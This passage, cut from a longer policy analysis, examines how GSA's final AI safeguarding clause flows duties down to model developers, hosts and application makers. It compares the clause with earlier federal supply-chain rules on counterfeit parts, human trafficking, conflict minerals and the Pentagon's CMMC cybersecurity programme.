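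The narrow reading is the stronger one, though a government lawyer could object that it leaves the words "design" and "development" without effect. Those words still cover a developer that hosts its own model and an application maker that trains a copy of a model on the agency's old letters. The drafting history also supports the narrow reading, since GSA deleted the definition of "LLM Developer" that the June draft had used to name these companies. Will also reads the final flow-down requirement as limited to subcontractors that handle government data.

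Whether the clause reaches a developer depends on what data the developer receives in practice. A developer that gets a few prompts to diagnose a fault has handled Government Data, even if it normally sees none. The final text lets firms that provide technical support, security and maintenance access the data "only to the extent necessary" for the contract. A developer that wants to avoid the clause can refuse such access, which protects claimants' privacy but leaves fewer people able to repair the model.

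Another weakness of the definition is that it covers firms that supply the prime contractor or "another subcontractor", and a firm in the middle of the chain might be neither. For example, the prime contractor might buy the letter tool from a distributor that only passes on the application maker's licences. The distributor handles no Government Data, so it is not a subcontractor as defined. Read literally, the definition then excludes the application maker, which receives every prompt but supplies neither the prime contractor nor another subcontractor. A contracting officer would surely resist that result and could argue that the application maker serves the prime contractor directly by running the tool, but clearer drafting would have avoided the dispute.

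### The benefit letters under the final text

In variant A, where the developer hosts the model, the clause covers the application maker and, most likely, the developer, because the developer receives the prompts, returns the drafts and operates the model. The developer's best argument against being covered is that it supplies the application maker in the same way as everyone else, and so does not act "in connection with the contract". That wording is broader than the FAR definition, which covers supplies or services "for performance of" a contract, so the argument is weaker under this clause than under the general FAR rules.

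The developer must still agree to the terms. If it declines, the prime contractor has to find another model or breach its contract, because "best efforts" limits only the due diligence duty and does not appear to excuse a failure to flow the terms down. The developer could also cite the overhauled FAR's ban on requiring commercial suppliers to accept unlisted clauses. GSA's class deviation departs from the GSAR, GSA's own regulation, so it is unclear whether it also overrides the FAR's ban.

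In variant B the clause reaches the cloud company, which handles the prompts and runs the model. It doesn't reach the developer, which designed the model but receives no Government Data and doesn't have to attest to anything. If the developer releases a version with weaker guardrails, the prime contractor must still notify the agency within seven days of identifying the change, but someone at the cloud company or the application maker first has to discover it from the developer's release notes or their own tests.

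In variant C, the clause covers the application maker and any company that rents it servers, but not the developer that published the weights. The developer has no data, and publishing a file for anyone to download probably does not count as supplying a subcontractor in connection with this contract.

The clause treats downloadable models differently depending on how much their developers publish. A model is fully open if its architecture, parameters, code and datasets for training and testing are all available for inspection. The prime contractor does not have to pass on the requirements about origin, ownership and foreign control for fully open models, or for components that meet the clause's definition of open-source software. This exception does not cover open-weight models, whose training code and data stay private.

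GSA's distinction has a reasonable basis, because a buyer can examine a fully open model's training data and code instead of relying on a promise about where it came from. But it fits poorly with the definition of a subcontractor, because the developer in variant C is outside the clause whether or not the exception applies, so no developer is there to accept the requirements. The distinction seems to affect the application maker and the prime contractor instead, which have to satisfy themselves about an open-weight model's origin without help from the company that trained it.

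### Few of the duties concern training or release

GSA named the March draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. By June the title referred to safeguarding data within those systems, and the final duties reflect that narrower aim. The table leaves out due diligence, attestations and notice of violations, which support every kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Main duties in the final text | Effect on a developer that handles no Government Data |
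|---|---|---|
| Protecting data | Limits on access by service providers; deletion at the end of the contract | None, since it has no data to protect |
| Securing systems | Rules on the origin, ownership and foreign control of the model | Indirect: others decide whether they can use its model |
| Testing, disclosure and behaviour of the model | Notice of harmful changes; trial of a successor; records of an agent's steps; government tests; suspension | Indirect: it can lose sales if the product fails |
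| Training and release practices | Reasonable efforts to train the model to answer factually | None |

The only duty that mentions training requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. In the benefit-letter example, the contractor has not trained any model. A flow-down can pass this duty to the developer in variant A. In variants B and C, the companies under contract can write better standing instructions or choose a better model, and those may be the only reasonable efforts they can make.

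None of the duties described by Wiley, Will and Zava governs how a developer tests for dangerous abilities before release, how it protects its weights from theft or when it should withhold a model. A developer could do all three badly and still sell to an agency under this clause, as long as the product behaved well and the data stayed where it should. Even for variant A, then, the clause reaches the developer mostly in its role as a host.

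### What remained of the "unbiased AI principles"

The duty about factual answers comes from a political dispute. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The other principle, ideological neutrality, is the source of OMB's rule against intentionally encoding partisan judgments. The order also requires contracts to make the vendor pay to decommission a model if the agency terminates them for noncompliance.

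OMB's December 2025 guidance on these principles, memo M-26-04, relies heavily on disclosure. Agencies are to ask for the model card, the usage policy, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo instructs agencies but cannot bind a developer by itself, so agencies need contract terms to hold developers to the principles. GSA's drafts were an attempt to write those terms.

GSA cut most of the wording from the final clause, including the list of principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", which had expressed the neutrality principle. It kept the truth-seeking principle almost word for word, except that it dropped "historical" before "accuracy" and required reasonable efforts where the order states an unqualified duty. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, the contractor must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods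 tied to the principles. The government also keeps the right to assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, supplied the "Hallelujah" in the article's title. She told Will that the changes show how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually", but that GSA could go only so far while the executive order stands. Variant B illustrates the contractual difficulty, because it would have required a prime contractor to promise that a developer it had never met did not intend to favour a party.

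Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", because different officials could interpret it in different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which works on civil liberties in technology policy, has a similar worry that an agency official might use the duty of objectivity to "force the hand of a vendor" for political reasons. CDT still considers the final clause a significant improvement, with a better foundation for protecting government data and fewer openings for political misuse.

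CDT's argument applies to the clause's reach as well as its wording. A clause strong enough to change how a developer trains a model could carry a sound safety requirement, or an administration's political preferences, to all of that developer's customers. The weaker clause limits the spread of both. Anyone who wants contract terms to govern training has to explain who would write those terms and what would stop a later official from rewriting them.

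### Should the duties follow the data or the control?

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and much of the disagreement was over which company should be responsible for a model that several companies handle. Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes open models, proposed that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, argued that the June draft placed obligations on publishers that might never receive government data. Those publishers could not have met the obligations, so the draft would in effect have excluded open models from government contracts.

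GSA adopted much of Nvidia's position, which is right about data protection. A publisher with no access to claimants' records cannot leak them, so requiring its signature would not make them safer. The same reasoning does not work for the model's behaviour, because the developer decides what the model learns and which guardrails it has before any Government Data exists. A rule that applies only to those who handle the data never covers those decisions.

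PSC, which had called flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable, also asked for a phased timetable and lighter burdens. The final definition removes most of the flow-down problem, but contractors still have to deal with the rules on origin and foreign control. They had about three weeks between the clause's publication and the date GSA's officers had to start using it for new contracts.

Palantir, which sells a platform on which agencies use other companies' models, objected to the idea that such a provider should meet the rule's standards for models outside its control. It called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement agreed that contractors can answer only for what they control. In comments that Will quotes, it said its members could not generally guarantee a model's neutrality, stop a commercial provider's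 staff from reviewing content or compel disclosure of a system's intermediate steps.

A platform company controls which models it offers, tests them, and can remove one that performs badly. Prime contractors in other industries routinely answer for parts they did not make, and charge for the risk. Palantir's objection is stronger when it comes to training, because however diligent it is, it cannot see or change what another company did a year earlier. GSA only partly met the objection. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but efforts-based standards apply to several of the harder duties.

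Nvidia argues that the developer should be excused because it doesn't have the data, and Palantir argues that the platform should be excused because it doesn't control the model. Both arguments have some merit, but if GSA accepted them in full, no company would be accountable to the government for the training of a model that its developer doesn't host. The final text comes close to that result. The prime contractor still has to choose suppliers carefully, and the agency can test the product and stop using it.

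Palantir also asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule and that the clause conflicted with customary commercial practice. The class deviation avoids the first argument for now because the clause formally governs only GSA's own contracting. Any commercial developer that refuses the flow-down can still make the second argument.

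The dispute over data produced one clear success, GSA's new definition of "Government Usage Context." Some information reveals government work without being a prompt or an output. For example, a developer might infer from a sudden rise in appeal letters that the benefits agency was about to cut payments. At a GSA listening session in July, Tillipman proposed that protection should depend on whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this by combining several records. GSA's definition is very close to her test. She told Will that it helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and letting vendors keep what they need to run the product, though she thinks much work remains.

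### Use of the clause since October

GSA's officers have had to put the clause into new contracts since 19 October 2026. They may choose to add it to existing contracts, but under Koses's memo this requires "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return. Older contracts may therefore run for years without the clause. GSA also planned to include it in an update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue, scheduled for 6 November.

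GSA gave no dates for formal rulemaking when it issued the clause, and on 27 November Zava still described the rulemaking as yet to come. The deviation stays in force until GSA either rescinds it or, after another round of public comment, writes it into the regulation. Neither Zava nor the FedScoop coverage reports an agency using the clause to suspend a model or a developer refusing to accept it, so it has not been tested against a reluctant supplier.

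GSA can avoid the flow-down problem by buying directly from the developer. On 27 October it announced a larger OneGov agreement with Anthropic, which gives agencies a 40% discount on the Claude models with no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) covers the price and the expiry of the earlier deal but does not mention the AI clause. OpenAI had reached a new OneGov deal the month before. If a developer signs such an agreement as the prime contractor and the agreement includes the clause, the developer owes every duty directly to the government, including the duty to train its model to answer factually. An agency that buys the same model inside another company's letter-drafting tool still depends on that company's contracts to pass the duties down to the developer.

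## How well have earlier flow-down clauses been enforced?

Outside cybersecurity, contractors have generally copied mandatory clauses into their subcontracts, but the government has seldom checked whether suppliers further down obeyed them. Most of the evidence comes from GAO and from inspectors general, who audit individual agencies from within. Their samples were often small, and they mostly examined agencies and prime contractors, so they learned little about the suppliers at the bottom of the chain.

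### What agencies know about lower tiers

A prime contractor's first-tier suppliers sell directly to it, second-tier suppliers sell to the first tier, and so on. A standard clause, FAR 52.204-10, requires contractors to report their first-tier subcontracts, as USAID's *Reminder on Subcontract and Subaward Reporting Requirements* explains. There are few records below that tier. GAO's *Federal Subcontracting*, from fiscal year 2015, compared four federal reporting systems and found that only one had any data on lower-tier subcontractors, and that data was incomplete. In the benefit-letter example, first-tier reports might name the application maker but not the model developer.

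The first-tier data have problems too. In 2023 GAO found that about 26% of the grant subawards on the government's public spending website, excluding COVID-19 money, were probably duplicates. That figure covers grants, not contracts, but recipients of both reported through the same system. Known subcontractors are also not always audited. According to Energy Communities Alliance's *GAO publishes report on DOE need to strengthen subcontracting oversight* (2019), GAO found more than $3.4 billion in Energy Department subcontract costs that had not been audited as required over ten years.

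The Defense Department has tried hardest to identify suppliers further down the chain. It relies on more than 200,000 suppliers, and GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) describes a five-year effort to trace those for the F-35 fighter. Officials learned the country of origin for first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts. They estimated that they had this information for less than 10% of all the companies that supply components and raw materials for those parts.

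The government's main procurement database listed the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 F-35 contracts, but some of the aircraft contained Chinese magnets that US law prohibits. The Defense Department learned of the magnets because the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, reported them, and GAO thought the department might not have found out otherwise. The department then issued two waivers to accept the aircraft. An official told GAO that production stopped for six months and that payments to the contractor also stopped, which gives other suppliers a reason not to report similar discoveries.

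Part of the problem is that no clause requires suppliers to provide the information. When the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's spare parts, surveyed 63 suppliers, 22 declined or did not respond and only five had given complete answers. Some that declined said they had no contractual duty to take part. GAO recommended that the department test such a requirement, and the department agreed. Some officials thought suppliers already had the data in their inventory software, while others expected large extra costs and thought some suppliers would withhold the information even with a clause.

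### Counterfeit electronic parts

Congress did the most detailed tracing of lower-tier suppliers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012) is the published record of a November 2011 hearing. The chairman said staff had asked large contractors and their testing companies to report suspected counterfeits from a two-year period. They reported 1,800 cases involving about a million parts, including used parts reworked to look new. The staff traced about 100 cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. Stars and Stripes' *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk, report says* (2012) adds that more than 650 companies, each with its own network of suppliers, had supplied the parts reported.

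In one case, transistors in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter had passed through six companies before reaching Raytheon. Raytheon had bought filters containing them from a Texas subcontractor, which had bought the transistors from an electronics recycler. The recycler had sold them as new after finding them in 72 pounds of surplus stock that a Massachusetts company sent it as scrap. Before that, they had passed through a Californian company, a British distributor and a company in Shenzhen. Raytheon learned of the problem only from the committee's investigation.

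Prime contractors also failed to pass on what they knew. In January 2010 BAE Systems, a lower-tier supplier, told Boeing, the prime contractor, that suspect parts in a patrol aircraft's ice detector were "unacceptable for use". Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011, after the committee had asked about the parts. GSA's AI clause is meant to prevent this kind of delay by setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting violations, but someone has to notice if the contractor misses the deadline.

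Contractors had little financial reason to look for counterfeits. Taxpayers paid nearly $2.7 million to fix suspect memory devices in missile computers. In a passage quoted by Defense Daily, the committee concluded that letting contractors recover such costs "does not encourage the adoption of aggressive counterfeit avoidance and detection programs". Congress changed this in the defence authorization act for 2012. Under the resulting rule, a contractor could charge the government for replacing counterfeits only if the government had supplied the parts and the contractor had an approved detection system and gave notice within 60 days.

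The Department of Defense (2014) then required its larger prime contractors to run systems for detecting counterfeits and to pass the requirements to every tier that supplied electronic parts. According to Crowell & Moring's *Department of Defense Final Rule on Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, the flow-down covered even commercial off-the-shelf items, going further than the general rules for commercial subcontracts. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) would review the prime contractors, who would oversee their suppliers.

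GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) examined seven large contractors about two years later. All seven were passing the clause down, which GAO confirmed by reviewing a sample contract from each. Four had met resistance from subcontractors that thought the clause did not apply to them. This is good evidence that companies copied the clause, though seven contractors are too few to represent the whole industry.

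The evidence on conduct is much weaker. All seven contractors had detection systems, but at least three had set theirs up before the clause required it. DCMA's data indicated that about 80% of the suppliers it reviewed had a process for tracing parts and about 70% had one for reporting and quarantining suspect parts. Having a process doesn't show that a supplier catches counterfeits, and DCMA had not yet reviewed any contract for compliance with the clause.

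Reports of suspect parts to the government's shared database fell after 2012, and totalled 526 over fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Officials and contractors attributed the fall partly to better purchasing. But a private database, ERAI, received more than 4,000 reports over roughly the same period, including some about commercial suppliers. Companies can report to ERAI anonymously, whereas some contractors feared that a supplier would sue them for naming it in the government's database. The Defense Logistics Agency filed only nine reports in five years, although it supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts. The fall could reflect fewer counterfeits, less reporting, or both. Reports to ERAI were still rising in 2024, according to Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI’s Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025), but ERAI recorded a decline in 2025.

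Some suppliers did face penalties. ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics* reports that in January 2012 the Air Force suspended a Shenzhen company that had sold about 84,000 suspect components. It is less clear how reliably the government recovers its money, though audits of defective parts in general give some idea. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Navy Defective Parts and Contractor Restitution* (2026) examined 21 selected types of part. It found that the Navy had obtained repairs, replacements or refunds for 1,597 defective parts worth $6.2 million, but had no evidence of restitution for another 49 worth $2.6 million, which made up 3% of the parts and about 30% of their value. The office's *Audit of Air Force Defective Parts and Contractor Restitution* (2024) found that the Air Force did not consistently hold contractors accountable in time.

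The government tightened its approach after GAO's review. In August 2016, another Department of Defense rule covered the sources from which contractors and subcontractors must buy electronic parts. GAO records that DCMA clarified its criteria for judging detection systems that December.

### Human trafficking

The trafficking clause, FAR 52.222-50, applies more widely than the counterfeits clause. It goes into every federal contract, and every contractor and subcontractor must include its substance in their own subcontracts. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022), it forbids practices such as withholding workers' passports and charging them recruitment fees. The FAR has required a clause against trafficking since 2007 and compliance plans for certain contracts since 2015.

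The stricter duties apply when work worth at least $550,000 takes place abroad, except for off-the-shelf goods. The contractor must have a plan to prevent trafficking and certify every year that it is following it. It must also collect certifications from subcontractors covered by these duties, and its plan must include ways to monitor them. The contracting officer receives the prime contractor's certification but does not have to ask for the plan. GSA's AI clause depends on similar paperwork.

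GAO's *Human Trafficking* (2024) examined 12 contracts from four agencies, chosen mainly for their size and their risk of trafficking. Nine failed at least one requirement, such as the need to obtain the contractor's certification. Contractors provided six compliance plans, four of which lacked a required element. The paperwork was often incomplete even at the top of the chain, where it is easiest to check. These figures do not measure how subcontractors treated their workers.

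Agencies imposed few visible penalties. The offices that can bar companies from government work told GAO that they had received no referrals of substantiated trafficking allegations in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, although the Defense Department's inspector general had investigated allegations in that period. Investigators may have substantiated nothing against a company holding a federal award. But in 2021 GAO had found that the inspector general and the Army did not report all their trafficking investigations as required, so the absence of referrals is weak evidence that contractors were behaving well. The only lower-tier penalties in GAO's summary came from prime contractors, some of which said they had taken action against subcontractors that broke their anti-trafficking policies.

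Officials' awareness seems to have improved more than their supervision. In the 2021 review, 12 of the 14 Army and Navy officials whom GAO interviewed did not know they had to oversee compliance with the trafficking rules, and nine had taken the wrong training. By 2024, most of the officials GAO interviewed had completed the training and knew how to report a violation. The two groups came from different agencies, so the comparison is rough. GAO had described similar failures of awareness and oversight in 2014, seven years after the first clause.

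### Conflict minerals

Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo can finance armed groups. Congress dealt with this through a disclosure law instead of a flow-down clause. Listed companies that need these minerals for their products must inquire where the minerals came from and, in some circumstances, investigate further and report the results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A manufacturer therefore still needs answers from suppliers many tiers away.

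After a decade of mandatory inquiries, most companies that investigate the source of their conflict minerals still can't determine it. For the 2015 reporting year, GAO (2016) estimated that 67% of the companies that performed due diligence could not confirm the source of their minerals, and about 97% could not determine whether the minerals had benefited armed groups. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings put the share unable to determine the origin at 53%, and its report on the 2023 filings put it at 62%. Because these are estimates and GAO worded the finding slightly differently each time, they don't establish a trend.

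A company can comply fully with the conflict-minerals law without knowing where its gold came from. Kavanagh writes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that finds it has bought minerals from an armed group only has to report the purchase and faces no sanction for it. The SEC also still offers relief from enforcement for some of the due diligence provisions, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. A contractor could likewise meet the "best efforts" due diligence requirement in GSA's clause without getting the information it sought, if a developer refuses to answer its questions.

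Companies did change some of their practices. Experts and industry representatives told GAO that the rule had raised awareness and helped with tracing, although smuggling still defeats tracing, especially for gold. But GAO's *Conflict Minerals* study found no improvement in peace and security in the Congo. The conflict has many other causes, so the law may have helped a little without any visible result.

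### Which conditions helped, and does AI share them?

Better choice of suppliers most plausibly explains any real fall in counterfeits. Staff of the government's database classed 88% of the suppliers named in its reports as independent distributors, so a contractor could avoid much of the risk by buying from the original manufacturer or its authorised sellers. An agency can likewise buy a model from its developer or an authorised cloud host, and be more confident about which model it is getting. But this helps less when a safety term concerns how the developer trained the model, because the developer's own conduct is then in question. In the counterfeit cases, the original manufacturer was honest and the danger came from the companies between it and the buyer.

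Inspection helped too. The Navy's laboratory at Crane, Indiana, could usually examine a suspect part and score the evidence within a month. Inspection has limits even for parts, because a counterfeit may work at first and fail later, as the chipmaker Xilinx warned the Senate committee. A buyer can inspect less of an AI model. The benefits agency can test the letters, but it can't tell from a test on delivery whether the developer keeps claimants' data or protects its weights from theft, and a hosted model can change after delivery.

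Detailed checks probably improve compliance, though GAO did not measure their effect. DCMA asked contractors general questions about flow-down, while the Missile Defense Agency had a checklist of specific steps for verifying it. The checklist approach would transfer easily to AI, where an official could ask to see the developer's signed agreement. Congressional scrutiny also had an effect. Reports of counterfeits peaked in 2011 and 2012, when Congress was investigating, and the investigation led some contractors to search their existing stock.

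The Army knows more about its ammunition suppliers than other programmes know about theirs, because the government develops the designs and owns the data rights. It used that knowledge to find several Chinese sources in the supply chain for artillery shells. Agencies don't have those data rights for commercial foundation models.

The comparison with AI is weakest on bargaining power. Raytheon can drop a small distributor, and a construction company can replace a labour broker, with little loss. A model developer is often larger than the prime contractor and earns most of its money elsewhere. The closer parallel is with the commercial suppliers that some contractors described to GAO. The contractors said that government sales were a small share of these suppliers' revenue and were worth less than the cost of complying with the anti-counterfeiting rules. They regarded the suppliers as low-risk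 and warned that the suppliers might stop working with the government.

Enforcing a trafficking clause differs from enforcing an AI clause because trafficking victims can report breaches themselves. A worker knows if an employer has taken her passport, and the trafficking clause requires a way for workers to report abuse without retaliation. A benefits claimant can't tell whether a developer has trained a model on her income details, so a whistleblower inside the company is more likely to reveal the breach.

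AI has an advantage over all three cases because the agency can usually find out who developed the model without tracing it through a chain of suppliers. Tracing the models and datasets that went into the developer's own product is harder. A contractor that had to vouch for all of those would be in much the same position as a manufacturer trying to trace its gold.

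## What happened when the Pentagon pushed cybersecurity rules down its supply chain?

For about a decade the Pentagon has required contractors to follow cybersecurity rules and pass them on to their suppliers. For most of that time it relied on the companies' own word that they complied. It planned to make outside assessments routine from 10 November 2026, but suspended the plan in July. The Pentagon's rules are the closest precedent for GSA's AI clause, because both apply to each company that receives the government's information and rely heavily on signed statements.

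### A clause that follows the information

The rules come from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the FAR. The clause protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified. A technical drawing of an aircraft part could be CUI. A company that holds CUI must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These cover subjects such as staff training, two-factor authentication and risk monitoring, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass these duties on to subcontractors, according to *CMMC Updates* from NCMBC, a North Carolina centre that supports military suppliers.

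Suppose a prime contractor sends the drawing to a machine shop, which forwards it to a company that coats the finished part. All three companies need the 110 controls, because a thief could take the drawing from any of them. A firm that sells the machine shop ordinary screws and never sees the drawing doesn't need them.

In the benefit-letter example, a developer that hosts its own model, and so receives the claimant's details, is like the machine shop, while one that never receives them is like the screw supplier.

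The Pentagon's clause depends on somebody labelling the information correctly. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that contractors have complained that the department marks CUI inconsistently. A machine shop that receives an unmarked drawing may not realise that the clause applies. GSA's AI clause should have less of this problem because it covers Government Data whether or not an official has marked it.

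### What auditors found when they looked

In a little over three years to June 2018, contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon, and the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined whether contractors had adequate controls. According to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), by the defence industry association NDIA, the auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate the contracts of only nine.

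MeriTalk counts ten contractors with weaknesses, so the two accounts don't quite match. Either way, the sample was tiny, and the auditors seem to have found problems at nearly every company they examined. Some companies did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some incidents went undocumented or untracked. FCW's *Defense contractors aren't securing sensitive information, watchdog finds* (2019) describes a routine failure to protect the department's information.

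The military services and defence agencies were also at fault. They had no process for verifying that contractors used the required controls, according to Inside Defense. The inspector general suggested writing a right to audit into contracts, so that officials could examine contractors' networks themselves. This would help most with prime contractors, because an agency that wanted to inspect the machine shop would need the same right in the shop's subcontract.

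Three years later the results were no better. The inspector general reviewed ten research contractors, and CSIS reports that all ten violated the NIST standard. If only half of all such contractors fell short, a random sample of ten would all fail about once in a thousand tries. But the auditors may not have chosen at random, and a company can violate the standard by missing a few of its 110 requirements. The result is good evidence that full compliance was rare, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could have broken in.

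The Pentagon introduced an interim rule on assessing contractors' cybersecurity in November 2020. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) notes that the rule did not apply to existing contracts, including those the audit reviewed, so similar weaknesses could remain undetected. GSA's AI clause also has a gap for older contracts.

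These audits concentrated on companies with direct defence contracts. They don't provide a failure rate for the suppliers below them, which is the figure most needed to judge a flow-down clause. Lower-tier suppliers are often smaller and have fewer security staff, so they probably didn't do much better.

### Certificates instead of promises

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify that companies meet cybersecurity requirements they mostly already had. The department announced a first version in 2019, and Congress called for a consistent cybersecurity framework in the defence authorization act for 2020. Companies objected to the complexity and cost, particularly of outside assessments, and the department published a simpler design in November 2021. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the simpler version has three levels,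 and the level a contract needs depends on how sensitive the information is.

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is any non-public information from a contract beyond simple payment data | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI unrelated to defence | 110 | The company, every three years |
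| 2, certified | Defence-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessment centre, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. The purchasing office chooses the level, and a bidder must meet it by the time the department awards the contract. A company that can't do so loses the work before it receives any sensitive files. Losing the work is a much stronger incentive to comply than the chance of a penalty years later. GSA's AI clause doesn't require developers to pass a comparable test before an agency can use their models.

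CMMC requirements flow down in a similar way. Before awarding a subcontract, the prime contractor must confirm that the subcontractor has the CMMC status required for the information it will receive. Off-the-shelf products are exempt, as they are from the FAR's basic safeguards, but a hosted AI model probably would not qualify for either exemption.

An outside assessor reads a company's policies and technical records, interviews its employees and tests selected security measures. If the company passes, it receives a certification status that it can show any prime contractor. Certification addresses a weakness of ordinary flow-down clauses. A prime contractor usually lacks the expertise to inspect a supplier's network, and the supplier has good reasons not to let a business partner, who may also be a competitor, inspect it. With a certificate, the supplier opens its systems to one assessor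 instead of every customer.

A model developer might find such an arrangement easier to accept than GSA's. Thousands of application makers may use the same model, and the developer can't negotiate disclosure with each of them. It could instead undergo one assessment that all of them could rely on. But somebody would first have to write the standard and train the assessors, and the Pentagon found both slow. The final rule establishing the programme came out in October 2024. Ninety-seven respondents commented on the separate proposal to put CMMC into contracts, according to the Federal Register (2025). The first phase, which required only self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025, more than six years after the audit that prompted the programme.

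### Too few assessors

About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. Each organisation would have had to assess about 870 companies every three-year cycle, or more than one each working day. The phased rollout was meant to give the assessment industry time to grow, but it would have had to grow very quickly.

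GAO found the Pentagon had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials said the department's leaders could issue waivers if outside circumstances caused serious trouble. GAO was unconvinced, because waivers would not fix the shortage and frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of verifying compliance. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document such risks and plan for them.

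Moving the checking to private firms meant that the Pentagon had to check those firms too. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes a 2025 inspector general audit of how the Pentagon authorised assessment organisations. The inspector general found that the department had not effectively implemented its procedures for making sure that they met all the eligibility requirements. This finding doesn't show that the assessors did poor work.

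AI would probably need fewer assessors, because far fewer companies train foundation models than make parts for the military. A small team could assess the main developers. Finding enough assessors looks easier than finding ones who are qualified to judge a developer's practices and independent of the few companies where they could have learned the job.

### What compliance cost, and who had to pay

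The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2. Roughly $31,000 of this would go to the assessment organisation, and the rest would cover the company's own time and preparation. The Small Business Administration estimates a much higher total cost of up to $594,000. The Pentagon's estimate is lower because it left out the cost of buying systems, hiring security staff and repairing a deficient network. CSIS complains, with some justification, that critics of CMMC confuse the cost of an assessment with the cost of meeting the standard.

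Contractors handling CUI have been required to have these controls since 2017. If such a company now needs several hundred thousand dollars to install them, it was probably already in breach of its contract, whatever it had reported. Much of the cost attributed to CMMC was therefore the cost of complying with an older clause that companies had accepted but not followed. They could put off the expense before 2025 because hardly anyone checked whether they complied.

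That argument does not apply to every small firm. The Pentagon expected most of them to need only Level 1, but prime contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that did not need access to CUI. The prime contractors were unsure whether they might share CUI with them later, and requiring Level 2 protected them if they did. Some Pentagon programme offices also began asking for Level 2 assessments in 2026, before the phase in which these were due to become routine.

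A flow-down clause can reach too far as well as not far enough. A large prime contractor loses little by asking a small machine shop for an unnecessary certificate, because the shop pays for it. The contractor could not treat a major model developer this way. The same clause might impose excessive duties on a small application maker and leave the developer's standard terms unchanged, even if the developer's conduct matters more to the product's safety.

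A company with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge allowable security costs to the government, while one with a fixed-price contract has to build the expense into future bids. The Pentagon declined industry's request to state that the costs of reassessment and recertification would be reimbursable. A newcomer may therefore have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete for its first defence contract, while an established supplier already has both.

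CSIS suggests ten-year government loans, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover some of the cost. It also suggests discouraging prime contractors from demanding Level 2 where Level 1 is enough. The second idea is cheaper and addresses the flaw in the flow-down more directly. But prime contractors will keep demanding too much if they are blamed for leaks and pay nothing to prevent them.

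### The phase that did not begin

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC programme, due on 10 November, which would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts. *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reports that industry executives had warned the programme was driving small suppliers out of military work. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs. In the Department of War's announcement, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens".

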